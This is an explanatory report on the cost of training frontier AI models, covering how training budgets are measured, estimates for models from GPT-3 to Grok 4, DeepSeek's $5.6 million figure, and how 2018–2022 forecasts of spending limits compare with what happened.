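# Training budgets for frontier AI models: whether they can keep rising and what would fund them

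## What a training budget is and why hardware progress matters to it

The training budget of an AI model is the money its developer spends to create it. For frontier models, the most capable at the time of their release, the largest share goes on computing. Developers such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google run tens of thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months to produce one model. Spending on training these models has multiplied every year for about a decade, faster than chips have become cheaper. How long that can last depends partly on who is willing to pay and partly on how much computing each dollar will buy.

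### What a training run uses

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a passage of text. Its predictions are worthless at the start of training. The chips compute the model's predictions for a batch of text, measure the error and adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. They repeat this with new batches, over trillions of words. Later stages train the model on worked examples and on tasks with a reward for success. All of this computation consists of multiplying and adding, so researchers measure the size of a training run by its number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 310 billion trillion FLOP.

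The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and draw around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so 100,000 of them need about 100 megawatts, not counting cooling. They also need servers and a fast network, because they exchange results throughout training. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the development costs of four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. Computing hardware accounted for 47–64% of the total, research staff (including equity) for 29–49%, and energy for only 2–6%. The breakdown omits data, which developers also pay for when they license text, hire people to write examples or use other models to generate them.

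Developers keep making training runs larger because larger runs have produced better models. Researchers describe this fairly regular pattern with scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its parameters, its training data and hence its compute increase. In the simplest form, the error is proportional to C^(−b), where C is compute and b is a small positive number. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the remaining error by about 11%. Steady improvement therefore requires multiplying compute, so a developer who wants the next improvement cannot spend just a little more than last time. Scaling laws describe prediction error, but they don't measure how useful the better model will be or what customers will pay for it.

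Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all.

### Four meanings of cost

A model's reported cost may refer to any of four quantities, which can differ by a factor of twenty or more. A hypothetical cluster illustrates the differences.

Suppose a cloud company buys 100,000 chips, with their servers and networking, for $4 billion, and spends another $1 billion on the building, power equipment and cooling. It rents the cluster to an AI laboratory for $2 billion a year, or about $2.30 per chip per hour. The laboratory uses 10% of the year's chip-hours (half the chips for 73 days) for the training run that produces its new model. Another 60% goes to experiments, failed runs and generating data, and the remaining 30% goes to inference, which means running finished models, mostly for customers.

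| Quantity | What it covers | Invented cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | The one computation that produces the released model | $200 million |
| Annual R&D compute | The final run plus experiments, failed runs and data generation | $1.4 billion a year |
| Whole compute bill | R&D compute plus inference | $2 billion a year |
| Capital cost of the cluster | Buying the hardware and building the data centre | $5 billion, once |

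The last figure is 25 times the first, and even the first depends on the accounting method. If the laboratory owned the machines, it could count only the value they lost during the run, which is the amortised cost. Under the formula used by Cottier and colleagues, hardware initially loses about 32% of its value a year, so using $4 billion of new hardware for a tenth of a year costs roughly $130 million, plus electricity. In their data, estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high as amortised ones.

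The gaps are similar in size in real cases. The same study estimates that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the amortised cost of the final run was $40 million. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with an earlier estimate of 9.6% at OpenAI. For the two Chinese developers, they took spending from stock-market filings and converted the FLOP of released models into dollars at assumed rental prices.

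Those shares imply that R&D compute is four to ten times that of the final runs, well above the 1.2 to 4 times that Cottier and colleagues assumed. Part of the gap probably comes from definitions. Denain and Wu count a whole company's research, in dollars, and a dollar of research buys fewer operations because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Three companies with wide error bars are weak evidence for the exact ratio, but the estimates would have to be very wrong for the final run to be the main expense.

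A company's total compute bill also includes inference, so two companies with the same bill can spend quite different amounts on research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. For Anthropic in 2025, it derives $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference from press reports. Both totals are about $6.8 billion. The roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI, is also a total bill, so it isn't comparable to GPT-4's $40 million.

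The compute used in a final training run and the amount spent on R&D compute can move in opposite directions, so whether a "training budget" rose or fell depends on which one the term refers to. GPT-5's final run took less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, while Epoch AI put OpenAI's R&D compute spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025.

### Compute, budget and price-performance

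Price-performance is the amount of computation a dollar buys. It links the money to the size of the run:

training compute (FLOP) = budget (dollars) × price-performance (FLOP per dollar)

The budget here is the money for computing in the final run. The equation holds by definition, provided that price-performance takes in everything the dollars go on, including servers, networking, electricity and time when chips sit idle. And because compute is a product, the yearly growth factors multiply too:

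growth in compute = growth in budget × growth in price-performance

Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year and training compute 5 times, so price-performance must improve by 5 ÷ 3.5, or about 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI also divided the performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, and found a gain of 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the second starts three years later and covers only chips. Still, both suggest that higher spending accounts for most of the growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, where growth factors add up, budgets account for 78% of that growth and hardware for 22%.

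If hardware stopped improving, budgets would have to grow 5 times a year instead of 3.5 to keep compute on the same path, and that difference compounds. The table starts from a $1 billion run and adds a middle case in which price-performance still improves, by 1.2 times a year.

| Budget needed for compute to grow 5 times a year | Price-performance grows 1.4 times | Grows 1.2 times | Stops growing |
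|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| After 1 year | $3.5 billion | $4.2 billion | $5 billion |
| After 2 years | $12 billion | $17 billion | $25 billion |
| After 3 years | $43 billion | $72 billion | $125 billion |

This calculation starts from a round number and is not a forecast. If hardware stopped improving, a developer could also let compute grow more slowly. With budgets still growing 3.5-fold a year, a 125-fold increase in compute would take about three years and ten months instead of three years. Freezing budgets while hardware kept improving would slow growth far more, and compute would not quite triple in three years.

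Epoch AI found that, for models since 2018, the number of chips in a training run grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year, the speed of each chip by 1.4 and the length of the run by 1.5. A longer run costs more but needs no extra chips, so developers have been able to increase the computation in a run faster than they enlarged their clusters.

Developers cannot keep lengthening training runs for long. A developer aiming at a fixed release date can start early and get more training time, or start late and use better chips and methods. If technology improves at a continuous rate g, the effective compute from a run of length L is proportional to L·e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that hardware improves by a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3, which makes the longest sensible run 8.6 months. It expects frontier runs to reach that length around May 2027,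 give or take two years. If hardware stopped improving, the limit would rise only to about 11 months. Past that limit, further growth in training compute has to come from more chips or faster ones, and if chips are not getting faster, the capital cost of the cluster must rise in step with the compute.

### What a slowdown in hardware gains could mean

The simplest kind of slowdown is a new generation of chips that improves on the last one by less than usual. It would be hard to recognise at first, because gains have never been smooth and a slow period can come just before a fast one. By Epoch AI's measure, price-performance rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

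One source of past gains does seem nearly used up. Chip designers have sped up AI arithmetic by using less precise numbers, and halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput. Common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. The 49% figure is adjusted for precision, so it excludes these gains. If they ended, that figure would not change, but the compute a developer gets per dollar would grow more slowly.

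Price-performance can also improve more slowly because prices rise. The most expensive part of an AI chip is its high-bandwidth memory, a specialised fast memory made mostly by Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Demand for AI chips pushed up memory prices across the electronics industry in 2025. Most buyers also pay Nvidia's profit margin, so competition could improve price-performance without any advance in engineering, and it could worsen if shortages let sellers charge more.

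Compute per dollar can improve more slowly for a whole training run than for the chips alone, because a run also needs servers, networking and power. Cottier and colleagues found that accelerators made up on average only 44% of the amortised hardware and energy cost of a final run. If chips became 1.49 times better per dollar while the other components cost as much per operation as before, the run would get only about 1.17 times more compute per dollar. This calculation understates past gains, because a faster chip also spreads the cost of its server and cabling over more operations.

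Money may not overcome supply limits quickly. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the shortages in 2025 were in high-bandwidth memory and in advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor in one unit. When chips are scarce, a bigger budget may only raise their price. It may also buy no extra chips until someone builds another factory, leaving the developer with unspent money and a smaller training run than it planned.

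### Better algorithms

Developers can also improve a model without a larger budget by getting more capability out of each operation. This progress has been fast, but its exact rate is uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Epoch AI thinks a several-fold annual fall is likely and a fall of tenfold or more is possible, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suspects that much of the gain comes from better data rather than better algorithms.

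Even at the low end of that range, algorithms would contribute more than the 1.4 times from hardware, but that doesn't mean they could replace growing budgets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that some of the most important improvements yield larger gains in larger runs, so a laboratory that stopped enlarging its runs might see its algorithmic gains shrink too. A better method also makes last year's model cheap to reproduce, for rivals as well, so a laboratory that wants to stay ahead has good reason to spend the savings on a bigger run.

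The largest laboratories now plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, which Epoch AI describes as substantially more than their current profits. The money would have to come from the laboratories' own revenue, lenders, outside investors, governments, the profits of large technology companies, or the wages that employers save through automation.

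## From GPT-3 to the models of 2026: what training has cost

Developers rarely publish what a frontier model cost to train, so most figures are outsiders' estimates. The most detailed come from a 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues. They started with a database of 796 notable models and selected those released by the end of 2023 that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at the time. The first version of the study covered up to 45 models and the revised version 41. They estimated the cost of final training runs in two ways, one based on the hardware and electricity used and the other on cloud rental prices. For four models, they also estimated the cost of experiments and staff.

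### Pricing GPT-4 step by step

The study's preferred method adds electricity to the amortised cost of the hardware. OpenAI has not said which chips trained GPT-4 or for how long. The table applies the study's formulas to GPT-4, assuming that OpenAI used Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip at the time, and ran it at a third of its peak speed.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one installed chip | $15,000 for the chip × 1.66 for the rest of the server × 1.23 for networking | about $31,000 |
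| Its value when training began | 21 months of depreciation at a continuous rate of 32% a year | about $17,500 |
| Computing time | 21 trillion trillion FLOP ÷ 104 trillion FLOP per second for each chip | 56 million chip-hours, or 6,400 chip-years |
| Hardware value used up | $17,500 × 6,400 × 0.32 | about $36 million |
| Electricity | 56 million hours × 0.66 kilowatts × $0.08 per kilowatt-hour | about $3 million |

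The total is $39 million, close to the published estimate of $40 million. At $31,000 a chip, $800 million buys about 26,000 chips, which ran for about 90 days. The run used up only about 5% of the purchase price, because it was short and the chip design was already nearly two years old. The unusual depreciation formula makes little difference here, since writing off the $800 million in equal parts over five years would also charge about $39 million to those 90 days.

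Either way, the calculation assumes that the chips do other useful work before and after the run. If they stood idle afterwards, their buyer would have spent $800 million on GPT-4.

The second method multiplies the same chip-hours by the price of renting the chip from a cloud company. It needs less information, since the rental price already includes power and networking. Cottier and colleagues used the discounted price for a three-year commitment, because the quotes they obtained suggested that large customers pay well below list price. Even with the discount, this method usually gives about twice the first method's figure, which would put GPT-4 at roughly $80 million. They think rental prices overstate the cost for developers that own their chips or have a private deal with a cloud company. OpenAI rented from Microsoft on private terms, so it probably paid an amount between the two figures.

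The third method covers GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. To allow for experiments and failed runs, the researchers multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor with a median of 2.2. To estimate staff costs, they counted the contributors named in each model's paper and generally assumed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of full working time on the model, at a median annual cost of $330,000. The number of named contributors rose from 25 for GPT-3 to 284 for GPT-4, while the hardware cost of all development rose from $4 million to $90 million, so staff remained about the same share of the total cost.

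Equity makes up a large part of staff costs, and without it staff fall to 19–33% of the development cost. This matters for funding because a developer needs no cash to pay staff in shares. Server parts other than the AI chips made up 15–22% of the development cost, and networking 9–13%. For the final runs in the larger sample, which exclude staff costs, chips made up 44% of the cost, other server parts 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%.

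### Estimates for individual models

The table gives the best available figures for the final runs of some well-known models. The amortised estimates are in 2023 dollars.

| Model | Developer and release | Cost of final run | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, May 2020 | $2 million | Estimated, amortised |
| OPT-175B | Meta, May 2022 | $2 million | Disclosed running time and hourly cost |
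| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | $40 million | Estimated, amortised |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google, December 2023 | $30 million | Estimated, amortised |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, July 2024 | $50 million | Estimated, amortised |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, December 2024 | $5.6 million | Disclosed chip-hours at an assumed rental price |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI, February 2025 | about $400 million | Estimated, rental price |
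| Grok 4 | xAI, July 2025 | $490 million | Estimated, both methods |

The estimates are rough. For models trained on Nvidia-style chips, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the central figure, so GPT-4's final run could have cost from $12 million to $160 million. For Google's models the range is 0.2 to 5 times, or $6 million to $150 million for Gemini Ultra. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and does not sell them, so the researchers estimated a price of about $5,000 a chip, a third of what they used for an A100. This low price is the main reason Gemini Ultra looks cheaper than GPT-4, although it took more than twice the compute.

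Chip-hours are the other large source of error. When a developer reveals little, researchers have to infer chip-hours from an estimate of training compute, which may be far off. Epoch AI grades the estimates in its database by confidence. The best should be right within a factor of three, the middle group within ten, and the most speculative within thirty.

The researchers could check their methods against only two models. One was OPT-175B, for which Meta's training log records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. The other was BLOOM, a language model that an international research collaboration trained on a public grant. Its final run cost about $1.2 million, judging by the size of the grant and the run's share of the project's energy use. For this model, the rental estimate was too high, at $2 million,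 and the amortised estimate was somewhat too low, at $0.8 million to $0.9 million. Both models are small compared with GPT-4, so the checks are weak evidence about frontier models, but they give some reason to suspect that the amortised figures are somewhat low.

xAI's Grok 4 is the most expensive model in Epoch AI's list of training costs. Epoch AI estimated that training it took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At about $2 an hour, that comes to $490 million, and the amortised method gave the same figure. This agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right, because both calculations use the same chip-hours, which Epoch AI estimated from vague public statements by xAI.

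No comparable figures exist for the models of 2026. *The price of the frontier*, by Poleg, charts the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's data, which in July 2026 was still Grok 4's, at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. The data cover only some models, and developers have probably disclosed too little about their later ones for anyone to estimate what they cost. It is less likely that no developer had exceeded Grok 4's cost in a year.

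### Growth of 2.4 or 3.5 times a year

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of final training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9 in the revised version of their study. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which summarises the first version, reported the same rate with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Costs estimated from rental prices grew at almost the same rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year in the revised version.

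The growth rate is more reliable than any single cost in the data. Underestimating server prices for every model would lower all the cost estimates together and leave the growth rate unchanged. But excluding the models trained on TPUs, whose prices are guesswork, raises the growth rate to about 3 times a year, though only 22 models remain.

A training cost of $40 million in March 2023, growing 2.4 times a year, reaches about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027. This is the source of the often-repeated 2024 forecast that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Uncertainty in the growth rate alone gives a range of about $600 million to $2.3 billion. In April 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. The estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 are about half that, though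 their error ranges are too wide to rule out a billion-dollar run in 2024 or 2025.

Epoch AI now says training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, a figure it gives alongside its compute trend for language models since 2020. Its list of individual model costs, which runs to Grok 4, still gives the older rate of 2.4. The two rates may both be accurate for different sets of models.

One difference is the starting point. The 2024 study covers all kinds of AI system, and in the early years some of the most expensive ones played games. Epoch AI lists DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero at $600,000 in 2017 and OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, at $4 million in December 2019, twice the cost of GPT-3 five months later. Language models started from a lower base and overtook these systems, so a trend for language models since 2020 is steeper. The newer figure can also include the expensive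 runs of 2024 and 2025, which came after the study's data ended.

Estimates of cost growth also depend on the method. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) combined the training compute of 124 systems from 2009 to 2022 with the general trend in chip price-performance, instead of pricing each system's hardware. It estimated that training costs grew about 3.2-fold a year, or half an order of magnitude.

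A simple check on language models gives a rate between the two. From GPT-3 at $2 million to Grok 4 at $490 million, the cost rose about 245-fold in just over five years, or 2.9 times a year. If the Grok 4 estimate is three times too high, the rate drops to 2.4, and if it is three times too low, the rate rises to 3.6, so the record-setting runs alone can't settle which figure is right. Around 3 times a year seems the safest estimate for language models, with 3.5 towards the upper end. The choice greatly affects any projection to 2030, because over five years the cost of a $1 billion run grows to $80 billion at 2.4 times a year and $525 billion at 3.5.

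### OpenAI's compute spending in 2024

OpenAI's spending in 2024 is the best-documented case of how a laboratory divides its compute, because journalists saw financial documents that the company had shared with investors. They reported that OpenAI recorded $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, and that it spread the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, which implies $2 billion of research spending in 2024. Outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between training and research, so Epoch AI added them to get its figure of $5 billion for R&D compute.

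It then estimated the cost of the final runs for models that OpenAI released or announced from about spring 2024 to spring 2025, to allow for the delay between training a model and releasing it. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of that cost. Epoch AI assumed that its final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million. For the other models, including GPT-4o, the video generator Sora Turbo and OpenAI's first reasoning models, it estimated the FLOP and converted them into dollars.

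OpenAI's final training runs cost around $500 million in total, a tenth of its spending on R&D compute. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments at various scales, the generation of training data, basic research and models it never released.

The exact share is uncertain because the documents date from September 2024, which makes the last quarter's spending a projection, and because the two-year schedule is a guess. But even if GPT-4.5 were at the top of all three ranges, which would put the cost of its run at $1.2 billion, final runs would still make up only about a quarter of R&D compute. A longer schedule for the research spending would lower their share further.

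The same proportions allow a rough guess at 2026. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference. If that held for the roughly $50 billion OpenAI committed to compute for 2026, and final runs again took a tenth of the R&D half, they would cost about $2.5 billion across all its models. Either share may have changed. Still, OpenAI now looks well able to afford a single run above $1 billion, and Anthropic probably can too. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

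### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In January 2025 many people began to doubt that frontier models needed such budgets, because the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had reported a much lower training cost. DeepSeek had released a language model called V3 the month before and put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. In January it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Both performed close to leading American models, and commentators compared the V3 figure with the billions that American companies were spending. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

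The number comes from a calculation in DeepSeek's technical report on V3. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 adapted to American export rules, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour per chip. Nearly all that time went to the main training stage, and the rest went to teaching the model to handle longer texts and to final tuning. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the work took about eight weeks.

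The claim is technically plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 3.3 trillion trillion operations (FLOP), by the usual rule of thumb of six per active parameter per token. Each chip had to run at about 35% of its peak 16-bit speed to finish in the reported time, which is good but not extraordinary, especially since DeepSeek did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic.

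DeepSeek wrote in the same report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes staff, chip purchases and the later training that produced R1. The $5.6 million is therefore the price of a final run at rental rates. It can fairly be compared with GPT-4's $80 million, which is on the same basis, but not with the $800 million of hardware behind GPT-4 or OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute. If final runs took the same share of DeepSeek's R&D compute as Denain and Wu found at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the R&D compute behind V3 would have cost between $25 million and $58 million.

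Even on the fair comparison, DeepSeek's final run for V3 cost about a fourteenth as much as GPT-4's 21 months earlier, and it produced a better model. V3 took 6.4 times fewer operations, and each operation cost a little less than half as much. Over those 21 months, the number of operations fell by a factor of 2.9 a year, and efficiency improved by more than that because V3 was the better model.

DeepSeek's figures roughly match the general trend. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, with better algorithms accounting for a factor of about 3. Those estimates are based on what companies charge for using models, not on training costs, so the match is only suggestive.

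Amodei made a similar argument in an essay that January. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He also wrote that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older for much less money, though the savings were far smaller than people were suggesting. He runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for export controls on chips, but his figure for Sonnet fits the estimates for other models of the time.

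A follower also needs fewer experiments. As Denain and Wu point out, it can read what the leaders publish, study how their models behave, or train on their outputs (distillation). Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. If followers skip much of the experimentation, final training runs should take a larger share of their R&D compute. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is only slightly higher than OpenAI's, so the evidence is limited.

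The annual budgets of Z.ai and MiniMax are a better guide to the cost of staying close behind the leaders than DeepSeek's single $5.6 million run. Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute over roughly the year to mid-2025, not counting its own hardware, and MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025. Each sum is less than a twentieth of what OpenAI spent in 2024.

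## Forecasts from 2018 to 2022 of when the money would run out

If training costs multiply every year, they must eventually exceed what anyone can pay. Between 2018 and 2022 several researchers tried to work out when that would happen, and most of their dates have now passed. Such a calculation needs the cost of the largest run today, the rate at which that cost grows and a ceiling on what anyone would spend:

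years until the ceiling = log(ceiling ÷ present cost) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

The date when the money runs out depends much more on how fast costs grow than on the spending ceiling, because the time to reach the ceiling rises only with its logarithm. If costs grow tenfold a year, a ceiling ten times higher delays that date by only one year.

### OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months

Forecasts usually started from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Danny Hernandez and Dario Amodei. It estimated the training compute of about fifteen well-known systems, aiming for accuracy within a factor of two or three. The earliest was AlexNet, an image classifier trained in 2012 on two graphics cards in under a week. AlphaGo Zero, five years later, used 300,000 times as much compute. The best fit to the data was a doubling every 3.4 months, or about 11.5-fold growth a year. OpenAI first published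 the figure as 3.5 months, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), and some later calculations use that number.

Amodei and Hernandez expected cost to limit the trend eventually. But they believed the largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. They concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon.

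The trend in OpenAI's "AI and Compute" ended almost immediately after publication. A LessWrong post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten doublings. Epoch AI also sees evidence that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it.

Lack of money is an unlikely explanation, since GPT-3's final run cost only about $2 million in 2020. The rapid growth from 2012 to 2017 looks more like catching up, and it was easier because it started from two graphics cards. By OpenAI's account, most researchers used no more than eight chips until 2014 and 10 to 100 until 2016, when better ways of dividing the work made much larger runs practical.

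### Carey's two ceilings

Two months after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could afford to continue the trend. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. At OpenAI's rate, compute grew tenfold in just under a year, while the price of computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Carey therefore concluded that the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

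| Most that anyone would spend on one experiment | Basis | When the trend would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | Yearly research budget of Amazon or Google | 2022 to early 2023 |
| $200 billion | 1% of US GDP, roughly the Manhattan Project's share | 2023 to 2024 |
| $200 billion, with new chips that make computing 1,000 times cheaper | As above | 2026 to 2028 |

Carey's formula uses 0.97 tenfold increases per year where it should use 0.97 years per tenfold increase. Correcting this brings the first two ceilings forward by three to six months. The one exception he allowed to the limits was that the trend could last much longer than a decade if economic output began to grow tenfold a year or more, presumably because of some extremely powerful AI.

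Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told a US House committee that he expected the trend to continue for another five years on proven hardware. Carey called this a bold prediction, because private companies would have had to drop out by then. Carey was right that the trend could not last that long, but spending on a single training run never came near either ceiling. The most expensive known run, Grok 4's in 2025, cost about a fortieth of the lower ceiling. At Carey's growth rate, the largest experiment that year would have cost at least $1 trillion.

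His starting figure was probably too high as well. He guessed that the final run for AlphaGo Zero cost about $3 million, five times Epoch AI's later estimate. But a fivefold error shifts the dates by less than a year when growth is so fast.

In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, revised in February 2019, Ben Garfinkel argued that it was at least as natural to read OpenAI's data as a sign that very capable AI would arrive later than people had thought, although many had read it as a sign that it would arrive sooner. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, the progress of those years had also taken more compute than they realised, so the returns on compute were lower. The growth was also less sustainable, for the reasons Carey gave. People treat the same pattern as bad news in drug development, where spending has soared while the output of new drugs has stayed steady. Garfinkel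 therefore expected AI progress to slow fairly soon, unless something major changed.

AI progress did not slow when growth in compute did. Progress since 2018 has taken far less compute than OpenAI's trend would have supplied, so Garfinkel's reasoning now supports the opposite conclusion. The returns on compute, helped by better algorithms and data, were evidently higher than he feared. If they had been as poor as the pessimistic reading suggested, investors would have had little reason to pay for larger runs.

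### Cotra's path for willingness to spend

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, did not extend OpenAI's trend. Her 2020 draft report asked when developers could afford to train an AI system as consequential as the Industrial Revolution, so she needed a forecast of what they would be willing to spend. In simplified form, it was:

cost of the largest run in year t = $1 billion × 2^((t − 2025) ÷ 2), up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy

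Cotra expected spending on the final training run to climb rapidly to $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, growing about 1.4 times a year. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains that Cotra worked backwards to this doubling time from estimates of what companies hoping to build transformative AI would pay for a whole project and what share would go to the final run. At that rate, spending would be $1.4 billion in 2026 and would reach the ceiling around 2042 if US GDP was $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3% a year. Cotra expected spending growth to slow before then, which would delay that date.

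Cotra's $1 billion forecast has held up well. When she made it, the largest language model had cost about $2 million to train. The estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 are roughly half her figure. She also expected that the most expensive model would be unreleased, in which case public estimates would not include it. In 2022, she lowered her probability of a $1 billion run by 2025.

Experienced forecasters did much worse in 2022, despite having two more years of information. That year the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests. About thirty of them predicted the cost of the largest training run, and their median for the end of 2024 was $35 million. GPT-4 had probably passed that by March 2023. Hadshar calculates that their forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply costs doubling every 8.4 years, which puts the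 largest run of 2050 at about $300 million. GPT-4.5 probably cost more than that in early 2025. Many of the forecasters had estimated the current cost and applied a modest multiplier.

Cotra's forecast that spending would double every two years after 2025 now looks too low. OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to perhaps $25 billion in 2026, whereas doubling would have brought it to only $10 billion.

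Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review of Cotra's report, finds that her forecasts of spending and the price of compute were roughly right. Her serious mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient a year, when the real figure was nearer 200%. Algorithmic efficiency isn't part of her spending formula, but the faster progress probably affected spending, because it gave developers models they could sell years earlier than her assumptions implied.

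### Lohn and Musser's run that costs as much as US GDP

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, returned to OpenAI's trend and extended it until the result became absurd. They worked at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They measured compute in petaFLOPS-days, each about 10^20 operations, and priced one at $450 on Google's rented chips. By the end of 2021 the trend called for a run of a million petaFLOPS-days, which would cost $450 million. If the price of compute stayed the same, the cost of the largest run would be:

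cost = $450 million × 2^(months since the end of 2021 ÷ 3.4)

Lohn and Musser projected that the cost of training a frontier model would pass $13 billion, the cost of finding the Higgs boson, in May 2023 and US GDP in June 2026. Allowing for cheaper chips moved the GDP date to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

Lohn and Musser did not expect anyone to spend such sums. They concluded that the trend had to break within two to three years, and suspected that it already had. GPT-3 had used less compute than the trend predicted, and a trillion-parameter model that Nvidia's researchers had outlined for about $19 million would have been a year behind the trend in October 2021. Their suspicion was correct. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have used more than 10^26 FLOP is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. Lohn and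 Musser's trend line for that month is at nearly 2,000 times that amount.

CSET's *AI and Compute* also calculated that, if the trend continued, a single training run would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years by December 2025. It assumed that data centres received about 35 million chips a year. That was probably too many, but even a tenfold error would have moved the date by only a year. The leading AI supercomputer in March 2025 had 200,000 chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

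Lohn and Musser did far better when they estimated the cost of GPT-4, which did not exist yet. They assumed it would be a hundred times the size of GPT-3 and used a scaling law to find the compute it would need. They arrived at 450,000 petaFLOPS-days and about $200 million. Later estimates for the real GPT-4 are about 240,000 petaFLOPS-days and $80 million at rental prices. Lohn and Musser were off by a factor of two or three instead of thousands, though some of this was luck, since they had only guessed at the model's size.

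### Compute growth, chip prices and willingness to pay

The forecasts are easier to compare as yearly growth factors.

| | Training compute | Compute per dollar | Cost of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | 11 | 1.2 to 1.8 | 5 to 8 |
| Cotra, 2020, for the years after 2025 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | 11.5 | 1 to 1.4 | 8 to 11.5 |
| Estimates of what happened | 5 | 1.4 | 2.4 to 3.5 |

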